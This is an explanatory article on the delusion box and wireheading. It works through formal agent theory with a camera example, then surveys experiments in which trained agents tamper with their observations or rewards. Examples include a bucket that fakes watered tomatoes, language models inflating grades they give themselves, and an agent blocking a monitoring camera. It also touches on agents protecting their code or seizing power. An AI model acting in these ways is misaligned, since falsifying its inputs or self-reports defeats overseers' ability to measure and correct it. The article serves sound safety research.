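# The delusion box, and whether an agent's epistemic subsystem should see its actions

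## Agents, histories and the division between believing and acting

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. Ring and Orseau introduced the term in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), a paper in the mathematical theory of rational agents, which studies idealised decision-makers to learn how real ones might behave. The idea formalises an older worry called wireheading, in which an agent raises its measured reward by interfering with the measurement instead of doing the task. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) traces that name to laboratory rats that neglected eating to keep activating a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.

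Many agent designs separate the part that forms beliefs from the part that chooses actions. This raises the question of whether the first part should have access to the actions the second has taken. One small example is enough to work through most of the arguments.

A room is in a good or bad state, each with probability 0.5. A camera pointed at the room shows "good" or "bad" and is correct with probability 0.9. Before the reading arrives, an agent can leave the lens alone or cover it with a picture of a good room. The picture makes the camera always show "good" but does not change the room.

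### The formal setting

At each discrete time step, the agent outputs one action from a finite set and receives one observation from another finite set. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). In the camera example, the actions are "leave" and "cover", the observations are "good" and "bad", and a history one step long might be (leave, "good"). The history contains what the camera shows but not the state of the room, so the agent has to infer that state.

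In this theory, an environment is a deterministic computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations. A mixture of programs represents chance. Four programs cover every case for a single reading of the camera.

| Room | Camera | Prior probability | Reading if the agent leaves the lens | Reading if the agent covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | correct | 0.45 | "good" | "good" |
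| good | wrong | 0.05 | "bad" | "good" |
| bad | correct | 0.45 | "bad" | "good" |
| bad | wrong | 0.05 | "good" | "good" |

The third column is a prior: the probability that the agent assigns to each program before it has observed anything. A program is consistent with a history if it returns exactly the observations in that history when it receives the actions in that history. The agent learns by striking out inconsistent programs and rescaling the weights of those that remain. Suppose it leaves the lens alone and the camera shows "good". The second and third programs drop out. The survivors have weights 0.45 and 0.05, and the belief that the room is good becomes

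0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

A "bad" reading through an open lens would bring the same belief down to 0.1.

The programs take actions as input and never predict them. The prior probability of a history, written ρ(h), is the summed prior of all programs consistent with it, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability of observing o next if the agent takes action a after history h. An action determines which column of the table the agent should read when the observation comes in, but does not eliminate any programs on its own.

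The last ingredient is a utility function u, which assigns every history a number between 0 and 1. Hibbard, like Ring and Orseau, builds the agent's choice out of two equations that refer to each other:

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

The first equation defines the value of a history as its utility, multiplied by a weight w that depends on how far in the future it lies, plus the value of the best action available from there. The second equation defines the value of an action as an average over the observations that might follow it, weighted by their probabilities. The agent runs this calculation forward to its horizon and takes the action with the highest value.

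Reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises a reward signal, is a special case. The reward arrives as part of the observation, and the utility of a history is the latest reward. But u can be almost any function of the history, whether it depends on the observations alone or on the actions too. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends the theory from rewards to a wide class of such functions. Some programs stop producing output partway through, which makes the probabilities of the next observation sum to less than one. The missing probability can be interpreted as the agent's chance of dying, in which case truncated histories also need utilities. This problem does not arise for the camera programs, because they always return a reading.

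### AIXI

Ring and Orseau pattern their agents on AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed as a formal definition of an optimally intelligent agent. AIXI is a reinforcement learner whose prior covers every program that could be its environment. It gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations are favoured. As in the camera example, but with vastly more programs, it discards those that disagree with the history, averages over the rest, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as only "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations to its choice but can never confirm that it has reached the right one. Scaled-down versions do run, and one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man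 and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The ideal is still useful because if an agent with unlimited computing power would tamper with its own sensors, the fault must lie in what it maximises rather than in poor reasoning. Hutter guessed in 2012 that AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, since an early death would reduce its long-run reward, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau on the point.

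AIXI is also separate from its world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents "dualistic" and compare them to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and learns about it only through the screen. The delusion box partly relaxes this separation by letting the agent alter its own observations. In the simplest version of the argument, the agent still cannot alter its own code.

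### The epistemic and instrumental subsystems

AIXI's formula already separates believing from acting. The probabilities ρ(o | ha) are its beliefs, and the maximisation over actions is how it chooses. Here, the epistemic subsystem is the part of an agent that forms beliefs or predictions about the world. The instrumental subsystem is the part that chooses actions, using those beliefs to judge how well it is doing.

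Engineers made this split long before anyone worried about delusion boxes. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, consider a robot that finds its way around an office building with unreliable wheels and unreliable sensors. Their controller has two components. A state estimator maintains a probability for each place the robot might be, and a policy turns those probabilities into an action. After every step the estimator computes a new belief b′ from the old belief b, the last action a and the current observation o:

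b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a moves the world from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to s′. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to sum to one.

Their smallest example is a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot starts with probability one third on each ordinary square. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. A move blocked by either end of the corridor leaves it where it was. If the robot then does not see the goal, the estimator gives 0.10 to the first square and 0.45 each to the second and fourth. If it had tried to move west and not seen the goal, the same formula would have given 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The observation is the same in both cases, so the difference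 comes only from the action.

The action enters the formula twice, through T and through O, the link between the state of the room and what the camera shows. Walking east works through T because it changes where the robot is. Covering the lens with the picture leaves the room as it was, so it works only through O.

In the robot, the two components are steps of a single calculation, and neither gains anything by misleading the other. Demski and Garrabrant describe a deliberately crude "straw agent" in which one component can gain by doing so. Its epistemic subsystem aims only at accurate beliefs. Its instrumental subsystem aims at success, which it measures by what the epistemic subsystem believes. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable than the epistemic one, it may find deceiving the epistemic subsystem easier than doing the task. Demski and Garrabrant concede that treating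 the two subsystems as separate agents with their own goals is "not particularly realistic". They do so anyway because they think conflict between the parts of a system is hard to avoid, especially when the parts emerged from training or search rather than design. They want designs that keep working when one part becomes more capable than another, a property they call robustness to relative scale.

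### Inputs, influence and score

The term "epistemic subsystem" covers quite different devices, and arguments about whether to hide actions from the subsystem go wrong when they ignore the differences. The important differences are in what the subsystem sees, what its output influences, and what its score depends on.

An action-informed subsystem receives a record of the agent's actions, and an action-blind one does not. The robot's state estimator and AIXI are both action-informed, but having the record does not settle what a subsystem should infer from it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI with a variant called joint AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as given and predict only the observations and rewards that follow. Joint AIXI's hypotheses predict the actions too, so each action shifts belief towards the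 hypotheses that gave it a higher probability. This can make joint AIXI's predictions worse, even in an environment that only returns the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1, as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct sequence of rewards shrinks to zero, while AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number. However, an adversary picks these actions, no computer program could generate them, and joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence when choosing its own actions. A rescaled version of joint AIXI's beliefs also learns to predict every deterministic computable environment.

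The state estimator sends its output only to the policy, but that output affects the world indirectly because the policy acts on it. A control path is a causal chain from a subsystem's output, through some part of the world, to the score that the subsystem is trained or chosen to maximise. One reader's comment on *Subsystem Alignment*, the 2018 forum version of that part of Demski and Garrabrant's essay, describes an extreme case in which a highly capable epistemic subsystem slightly distorts its beliefs so that the rest of the agent gives it more control, then uses that control to make the world easier to predict. The reader thinks this is pretty unrealistic and expects a badly built system to go wrong in a less orderly way. Still, the example shows that a control path would need a score for accuracy and a way for the output to change the thing predicted.

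With the camera, a designer could score the subsystem on predicting the next reading or on judging the state of the room. Only the first is easy to check, because the camera supplies the reading but not the room's actual state. The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses an example similar to the covered camera, in which a vault guards a diamond. A predictor takes in camera observations and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show. This predictor is action-informed, but it doesn't judge whether the diamond is still there. The robot's estimator has no score, since it applies Bayes' theorem to a model that somebody supplied.

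Accuracy can be the wrong target even without tampering. Another comment under *Subsystem Alignment* gives the example of a self-driving car that is unsure whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour injures or kills. An experiment would settle the question, but the car should not run it. If the subsystem that controlled the steering were scored only on knowledge, it would have an incentive to run the experiment.

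Hiding the agent's actions changes what the epistemic subsystem sees. It does not by itself remove a control path or alter the score.

In the covered-camera example, suppose the instrumental subsystem judges its success by the probability that the epistemic subsystem assigns to the room being good. A "good" reading through an open lens makes that probability 0.9. The epistemic subsystem always receives the camera's reading. Does it help or harm to hide from it whether the lens is covered?

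In a third comment on *Subsystem Alignment*, a reader argues that hiding actions from the epistemic subsystem does harm. The commenter presents this as a nitpick, but calls the straw agent's blindness to actions a "bigger issue" than its unrealistic pair of competing agents, because the record of actions is the easiest way to tell delusion-box behaviour from good behaviour. Hibbard's approach also supports making actions visible, since his agents learn their model of the environment from actions and observations together. The case for hiding actions is that a predictor with no record of them has less information to use for steering the world, if its score would reward steering, and cannot mistake the agent's own choice for evidence about facts that the choice did not depend on.

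## The delusion box and four agents that are offered it

All four agents that Ring and Orseau study are action-informed, so each has a record of any change it makes to its own input. Three of them tamper with that input anyway, so seeing its own actions is not enough to keep an agent away from a delusion box.

### How the box works

Ring and Orseau split the environment into two parts. An inner environment produces observations in the usual way, and the delusion box sits between it and the agent. The box is a function d that takes an observation oᵉ from the inner environment and returns the observation o that the agent receives:

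o = d(oᵉ)

Each action is a pair, a = (d, aᵉ), in which d is a program the agent chooses for the box to run and aᵉ is an ordinary action that goes to the inner environment. At the start, d is the identity function, which returns every observation unchanged. The inner environment has no access to d, so it cannot react to the tampering.

With only two possible observations, "good" and "bad", the agent can choose among four functions: leave the reading alone, always return "good", always return "bad", or swap the two. The picture over the lens is the function that always returns "good". Swapping loses no information, because an agent that knows it chose the swap can reverse it. Always returning "good" destroys whatever the reading would have revealed about the room, even if the agent knows what it has done.

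A learning agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored its surroundings and assigns a probability P(DB) to the existence of a delusion box. They ask how high P(DB) must be before the agent expects to do better with the box than without it.

The four agents share the value equations from the previous section and differ only in the utility function u and the weight w on future steps. The last two columns of this table apply each definition to a single camera reading, where "good" counts both as a reward of 1 and as reaching the goal.

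| Agent | Utility of a history | Future steps that count | Expected utility, lens open | Expected utility, lens covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward, from 0 to 1 | the next m steps, equally | 0.5 | 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | all, each worth half the one before | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the observation correctly, otherwise 0 | the next m steps, equally | 0.5 | 1 |
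| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | only the step m steps ahead | −0.5 | −1 |

The camera shows "good" half the time when the lens is open, and either reading eliminates half of the prior weight. When the picture covers the lens, the reading is certain and eliminates nothing. The first three agents therefore do better with the lens covered, and the knowledge-seeking agent does better with it open. The full arguments extend this comparison to agents in an unfamiliar environment who are unsure whether a box exists.

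### Reward and goals

Suppose the reward-seeking agent, which Ring and Orseau call the reinforcement-learning agent, programs the box to return a reward of 1 at every step. The agent then receives 1 at each step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so its average reward from trying is at least P(DB), the probability that the box exists.

Now suppose it leaves its input alone. If a box exists, the agent earns its ordinary average reward, r̄. If no box exists, the derivation generously allows it the maximum of 1. Its average reward is then at most

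P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1 = 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r̄).

Using the box is certain to look better once P(DB) exceeds this amount, which happens when

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄).

For the camera agent, r̄ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.67. An agent that already earns 0.9 has more to lose if the box doesn't exist, and its threshold is 0.91. These thresholds are upper limits, because the derivation assumes the worst about trying the box and the best about a world without one. An agent that expected to earn 0.5 without using a box, whether or not one existed, would switch once P(DB) passed 0.5. Hibbard restates the argument and adds that exploration can bring P(DB) arbitrarily close to 1. If it does, the agent will eventually use the box for any r̄ below 1.

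The reward is only one part of this agent's observation, so the agent can fake it and still receive accurate information about everything else. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason. The camera agent cannot fake its reward without also corrupting its information, because a single reading supplies both. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent has less incentive to tamper when it shares an observation with its reward function than when the two have separate sensors, since it may need the information to earn reward later.

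The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Its goal is a condition on its observations. Suppose the camera never errs, the room is bad, the agent can repair the room, and the goal is three "good" readings in a row. Covering the lens would achieve this in three steps. Repairing the room would take ten steps, seven for the repair and three for the readings.

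The fake is worth at least P(DB) · 2^(−3), and the honest route at most 2^(−10). In general, if the shortest faked success takes |o⁺| observations and the real route takes l actions, the agent will use the box once

P(DB) > 2^(|o⁺| − l).

In the example, the threshold is 2^(−7), or about 0.008, so an agent that gave the picture a one in a hundred chance of working would abandon the repair to try it. The threshold is this low because the discount is so steep that success at step three is worth 128 times as much as success at step ten. If each step of delay reduced the value by only 1 percent, the same derivation would give a threshold of about 0.93. The conclusion that a goal-seeking agent eventually uses the box would still hold, but the agent would need to be fairly sure the picture would work, and a slight suspicion would not be enough.

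### Prediction and knowledge

The prediction-seeking agent predicts by weighted vote: it adds up the weight of the remaining programs that predict each possible observation and picks the observation with the most. When it is wrong, the programs that predicted the actual observation had at most half of the weight, so every error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the true environment has a prior probability of 1/8, the agent can make at most three errors, because a fourth would eliminate the true environment too. In general, the agent makes at most about −log₂ ρ(q) errors in an environment q, so it can make more errors in complicated environments, which have lower priors.

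Many programs contain a delusion box, and their combined prior is higher than that of the one true program. Suppose the combined prior is 1/4 and the prior of the true program, which describes a complicated world, is 2^(−1000). The agent then needs about two errors to learn that there is a box and up to 1,000 to learn to predict the world behind it. Once the programs with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent can set the box to return the same observation forever. All of those programs predict that observation, so the agent predicts it too and never makes another error.

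To get this result, the agent has to hide the inner environment from itself. Unlike the reward-seeking agent, it cannot keep the informative part of its observation, because that is the part it fails to predict. The gain depends on how hard the environment is to predict. In a simple environment, the agent would soon stop making errors even without the box, and in the example the box prevents at most about 1,000 errors. In a world where chance events keep occurring, the number of errors it could avoid would grow without limit.

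This agent uses its actions to make its predictions, so its score depends on them. Making the score depend on actions is therefore not enough to prevent tampering if the score still rewards predictable observations.

The knowledge-seeking agent responds to the same two numbers in the opposite way. Its utility, −ρ(h), rises as it rules programs out. Every program with a box predicts a constant output from the box, so that output rules out none of them. As long as the agent relies on it, ρ(h) cannot fall below 1/4, but observations from the inner environment can lower ρ(h) towards 2^(−1000).

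Ring and Orseau make this argument for the optimal version of the agent, which plans with full knowledge of the true environment but still measures what it has learned against the original prior. They claim only that this version will not use the box "consistently". Occasional use might do no harm, because only the agent's knowledge at one distant step counts and because a function such as the swap loses no information.

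They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad abilities comparable to a human's. Hibbard is unconvinced, because the agent's utility function and horizon are very specialised and designers will want agents for many other tasks. An agent that only gathers knowledge will not repair a room unless doing so is informative. The definition of a knowledge-seeking agent also needs refinement for environments with random noise, which can surprise an agent without teaching it anything useful.

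### Why better information would not stop them

The three agents that use the box understand what it does. Suppose the camera agent covers the lens and sees "good". All four programs in the earlier table return that reading when the lens is covered, so the agent can't rule any of them out, and its belief that the room is good stays at 0.5. It knows it has learned nothing about the room. It covered the lens because it scores 1 for a "good" reading and nothing for the state of the room.

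*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) separates an agent's belief about the reward it was sent from its belief about the reward it will observe. In the paper's model, a judge sends an inner reward based on the true state of the world. A delusion function, which is part of that state, may change the reward before the agent observes it. The paper's example is a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss and can rig its own sensor. If the program doesn't know which positions count as wins, and the judge can send only 1, 0 or −1, it assigns a probability of 1/3 to the judge having sent a 1 and a probability of 1 to its rigged sensor reporting a 1. Both beliefs are reasonable, but an agent that maximises observed reward acts on the second.

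Everitt and Hutter compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that gives its user a life of pleasant illusions. People offered the machine are told exactly what it does, so those who accept have made no factual mistake. Everitt and Hutter say a reward-maximising agent would enter the machine, while an agent whose utility depends on the actual state of the world would not.

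Better information can make an agent tamper sooner. The reward-seeking agent holds off while P(DB) is low and starts to tamper once it has learned enough about the box to pass the threshold. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine would use the box too. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed this program to rewrite its own code whenever it can prove that the change would increase its expected utility. The proof requirement guards against changes that would lower its utility, but doesn't stop it from using the box, which raises its utility.

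The result does not depend on AIXI's prior either. Hibbard points out that the arguments work however the agent calculates the probability of its next observation, and that they still hold if a single most probable model replaces the mixture of programs. Everitt and colleagues find the same incentive using diagrams whose arrows show what causally affects what. Tampering can be a means to reward if the agent can change the link between the world and its observations and that change increases the reward it observes. Both conditions can hold even when all the agent's beliefs are correct. The diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, so Everitt and colleagues say only that an ordinary reinforcement learner "may" have a reason to tamper.

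The reward-seeking agent's epistemic subsystem is working well. The agent's instrumental subsystem chooses actions by the reward they will bring, without using the belief about the room. The straw agent that Demski and Garrabrant describe has an instrumental subsystem that measures success by what the epistemic subsystem believes, so this agent gains from covering the lens only if doing so changes the belief. The reward-seeking agent gains either way, so its behaviour does not settle whether the straw agent would benefit from having its actions hidden or shown.

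### How much the arguments prove

Ring and Orseau label their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, though they give proofs where they can. Hibbard also describes the arguments as formally written but incomplete as proofs. The arguments for different agents have gaps in different places.

For the reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents, the algebra is sound once P(DB) is high enough, but the assumption that it gets that high is less secure. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has already explored its environment, yet later in the same paper they argue that a related agent may stop exploring. In their example, one action appears to make the environment delete the agent's code for a step, and the agent eventually never tries that action again, even if it has become harmless. They adapt this argument from an earlier proof about AIXI. An agent that avoided the box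 for similar reasons might never learn enough about it to choose to use it.

For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau count errors but do not derive a threshold by comparing the values of using and avoiding the box. For the knowledge-seeking agent, their argument covers only the optimal version, and they say they "expect" the learning version to behave similarly. These gaps do not make the conclusions implausible, but they mean that the conclusions describe what capable agents would do after learning enough and do not predict when a particular learning system will start to tamper.

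### When the agent can die

So far, using the box has carried no risk, because nothing could alter the agent's code. Ring and Orseau then move the code into the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it, and compare the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent whose utility is 1 while its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. In the special case they analyse, the environment can either leave the reward-seeking agent as it is or turn it into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The intact agent can set its reward to 1 permanently while still receiving accurate information about threats through the rest of its observation. Its reward is then 1 exactly when its code is intact, which matches the survival agent's utility function. The optimal versions of the two agents therefore behave identically, and Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume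 that the learning version will do much the same. The result counts against Hutter's guess that the risk of an early death would probably deter AIXI from hacking its reward, since an agent can protect itself while using the box. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because watching for threats means receiving observations that it may fail to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent must also protect its code, but survival alone does not satisfy it, since an intact agent can still fail to learn. Wyeth and Hutter say that AIXI might arguably protect itself more actively, by seeking power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose.

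### Tampering, wireheading and honest error

An agent can use a delusion box without a measured reward, which wireheading requires. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the box a precise analogy to the original rat experiment when the agent is a reinforcement learner. In both cases, an action directly raises the reward. The analogy is looser for other agents, which have no reward signal to raise, though Hibbard thinks the box is still a natural way to extend the idea. A reward-seeking or prediction-seeking agent that covers its camera is using a delusion box, but only the reward-seeking agent is also wireheading.

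Feeding false information to a reward function also differs from changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues identify the first with the delusion box problem. One of their hypothetical examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. For the second, they point to versions of the video game Super Mario with a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set the score directly. A reward function can in principle penalise an agent for sending it false inputs, but it cannot penalise anything once the agent has replaced it.

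Ring and Orseau's definition blurs this line, because their agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so the box can change the reward directly. Other writers draw the line in different places. Everitt and colleagues note that people sometimes use "wireheading" for tampering with the reward function's code or output. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies the word to any interference with how rewards are computed or observed, and treats it as one kind of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward function. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* lists tampering with a reward function's inputs separately from reward hacking, and says that people call several things wireheading.

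Covering a lens with a picture is also hard to define as tampering, because the camera still shows exactly what is in front of it and so, in one sense, is working normally. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider only the features of the world that matter for the task. An agent tampers if it changes the relationship between those features and the observation by more than the designer intended. Turning a camera changes what it shows within the intended range, but putting a picture in front of it goes beyond that range because the designer wants to know about the room.

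They illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal. By visiting a special square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to part of a camera lens. It observes the most reward if it fills all four squares of its view with fakes and then walks to the goal area.

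Real cases can be harder to classify. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* cites as an example of reward hacking a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it appeared to have grasped the object. By Everitt and colleagues' proposed test, this could also count as tampering with the input, since the view no longer showed whether the gripper was holding anything.

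Honest error is easier to distinguish from both. Suppose the agent leaves the lens open, the room is bad, and the camera shows "good" by mistake. The agent's belief that the room is good rises to 0.9, which is a reasonable response to misleading evidence, and a second camera would probably correct it. In a worse case from Hibbard, someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. Hibbard regards such failures as much simpler than wireheading. Accurate information would have prevented the accident, whereas the reward-seeking agent covers the lens because it has accurate information about the picture.

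A record of actions helps only with changes the agent makes itself. If a draught blew the picture across the lens, the record would still show "leave", and even an action-informed agent could treat the false reading as evidence about the room.

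## Experiments in which trained agents can alter their own signal

Ring and Orseau's agents use the delusion box because they calculate that it increases their expected utility. Trained agents learn by trial and error from limited data, so they might never find a box that an ideal agent would use, or might keep using one that an ideal agent would try once and leave. Researchers have trained some agents that tamper as the theory predicts, and others that fail at a task when a box is available, even though doing the task would have brought more reward.

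### The tomato-watering task

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small version of the delusion box. An agent walks around a grid and waters tomato plants by stepping on them. At each time step, each tomato has a 3 percent chance of drying out, and the agent earns reward for the number that look watered. One square holds a bucket. While the agent stands there with the bucket over its head, every tomato looks watered, so it collects the maximum reward even as the plants dry out. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

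Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learners, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both earned high reward but a low hidden score, because they altered their observations instead of watering. Using the bucket maximises the reward, so this agrees with the theory's conclusion about reward-seeking agents. It also shows that ordinary learners can find the exploit, although Leike and colleagues had to tune the algorithms considerably before they maximised even the visible reward, and left out the worst quarter of the runs.

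They also ask how an agent is supposed to know that the bucket is a cheat and not an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant. A record of the agent's moves doesn't settle this, because the entry for walking to that square is the same whether it holds a bucket or a sprinkler. An evaluator would also need to know what the square does.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the task to four language models without training them on it. GPT-5-mini earned an average reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, and GPT-4.1-mini earned 10.72 and 3.64. One Qwen3 model had a smaller gap between the two, and another scored 5.01 on both. All four scored far below the maximums of roughly 55 for the reward and 15 for the hidden score.

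Çağatan and Zhao consider the larger gaps consistent with exploiting the bucket. However, their prompts did not mention the goal or the reward, so a model could have moved under the bucket for unrelated reasons. In another of their tasks, which tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, a Qwen3 model scored well only because it misidentified the interruption square as an item to collect.

They also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, though not on the tomato task. One of their tasks has a shortcut across a square that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The trained models settled on the shortcut, and extending their record of their own past actions and observations from 2 steps to 10 made no difference. The reward was the same in both cases, so the longer record gave the models no incentive to avoid the shortcut.

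### A capped reward with a reset button

Using the bucket earns the agent more than honest watering, but *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested an exploit that earns less than honest work. Designers often add a bonus to help an agent learn the intermediate steps of a task. A capped bonus might seem safe, because an agent that games it can't earn more than the cap.

Metoyer modelled the bonus on drives such as hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, grows a little at every step, and falls when the agent meets it. The agent's total drive is the sum of the squared needs,

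D = n₁² + n₂² + n₃²,

and its bonus at each step is the amount by which D falls. If D rises, the bonus is negative. When the bonuses are added up over an episode, the drives in between cancel, leaving the starting drive minus the final drive. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so no behaviour can earn a total bonus above 0.75.

The tamper action is a button that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it on the first move gives the full reward of 0.75, and each later press gives a reward only for the drive that has built up since the previous press. The button changes the needs, which are inputs to the reward function, but not the function itself.

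Metoyer used two puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Solving either puzzle earns a reward of up to 1, with less for slower solutions. Metoyer trained the agent with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 2 million steps per run. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90 percent of the time at the end of training. In the table below, normalisation is a PPO setting that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

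| Puzzle | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Runs solved with the button | Runs solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents with the button solved the puzzle in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Metoyer registered these comparisons, writing down the predictions and statistical tests before training. The registration dates are self-reported, but the paper also lists the 9 of its 23 hypotheses that failed.

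Agents that fail in this way earn less reward than they could by solving the puzzle. An agent that never solves it can earn at most 0.75 in total. After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 DoorKey layouts and found that solving the puzzle with one or two presses along the way earned at least 1.46 on every one. In a simplified DoorKey grid with slowly growing needs, the best possible agent presses once and then reaches the goal in 12 steps. The trained agents earned about 0.7, nearly all of the available bonus and almost none of the task reward.

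It is unclear whether they learned to tamper at all. Their choices stayed close to random, and an agent choosing at random among seven actions presses the button on about 14 percent of its steps. When needs grew slowly, the trained agents pressed it less often, on 6 to 10 percent of steps. Metoyer therefore thinks it safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task. One explanation, which Metoyer did not test, is that a nearly random agent already presses often enough to collect most of the bonus, and these frequent small rewards then make it hard to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training logs fit this explanation. Of 77 DoorKey runs that reached the goal at least once but did not end up solving the puzzle, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before their success declined.

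Metoyer then penalised the agent for each press, in DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation on. With no penalty, 1 of 20 runs solved the puzzle. A penalty of 0.01 raised this to 3, a difference that could easily be chance, while penalties of 0.1 and 1 both raised it to 20. Metoyer had predicted only about 3 solved runs at 0.1. In the simplified grid, the best possible agent stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so the trained agents recovered somewhere above that threshold.

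Without a penalty for the press, the reward depends on the needs and on solving the puzzle, so the press affects it only by changing the needs. Adding a penalty makes the reward depend directly on the press as well. The weak result at 0.01 suggests that making a score depend on the tampering action does not deter tampering if the penalty is too small.

### Models that grade themselves

Language models can tamper more simply if their training lets them report their own score. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

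- **Control:** the model answers, and an external score of the answer is its reward.
- **Honest:** the model answers and then grades itself from 0 to 1, but the reward is still the external score.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answers and grades itself, and the grade is its entire reward.

The second and third conditions use identical prompts, so any difference between them comes from rewarding the model for the grade it gives itself. On summaries, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In Control, both were about 0.20.

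Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. This gap grows if the grades rise or the work gets worse. For Llama's summaries, it was about 0.90. If the model had worked as accurately as it did in Control, the same grades would have left a gap of 0.75, so worse work accounts for only about 0.15. Some inflation also appeared without any incentive. On summaries, inflation was about 0.55 in Honest and 0.92 in Selfgrade. On the other two tasks, where right answers are clear, the Honest models showed almost none.

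The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. Selfgrade does not reward good summaries, so Llama may never have learned to write them, rather than having learned and then stopped. Mistral inflated its grades in Selfgrade but still got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right, so a model can inflate its grades and still do the task.

In all three conditions, the evaluator reads part of the model's output, and so part of its action. In two of them, it reads the answer and compares it with a reference. In Selfgrade, it reads only the grade, which the model can set to anything. Seeing an agent's actions therefore helps an evaluator little if the evaluator accepts the agent's own assessment of them.

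### Approving actions instead of outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether an evaluator should judge actions. In its Camera Dropbox gridworld, an agent should score once by moving a block, but it can also obstruct the camera that monitors it and then score twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the agent for outcomes. Under MONA, the agent optimises only its immediate or near-term reward. An overseer supplies the foresight by rewarding each action for how useful it expects the action to be, without looking at what the action led to.

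Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary learner blocked the camera and double-scored 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

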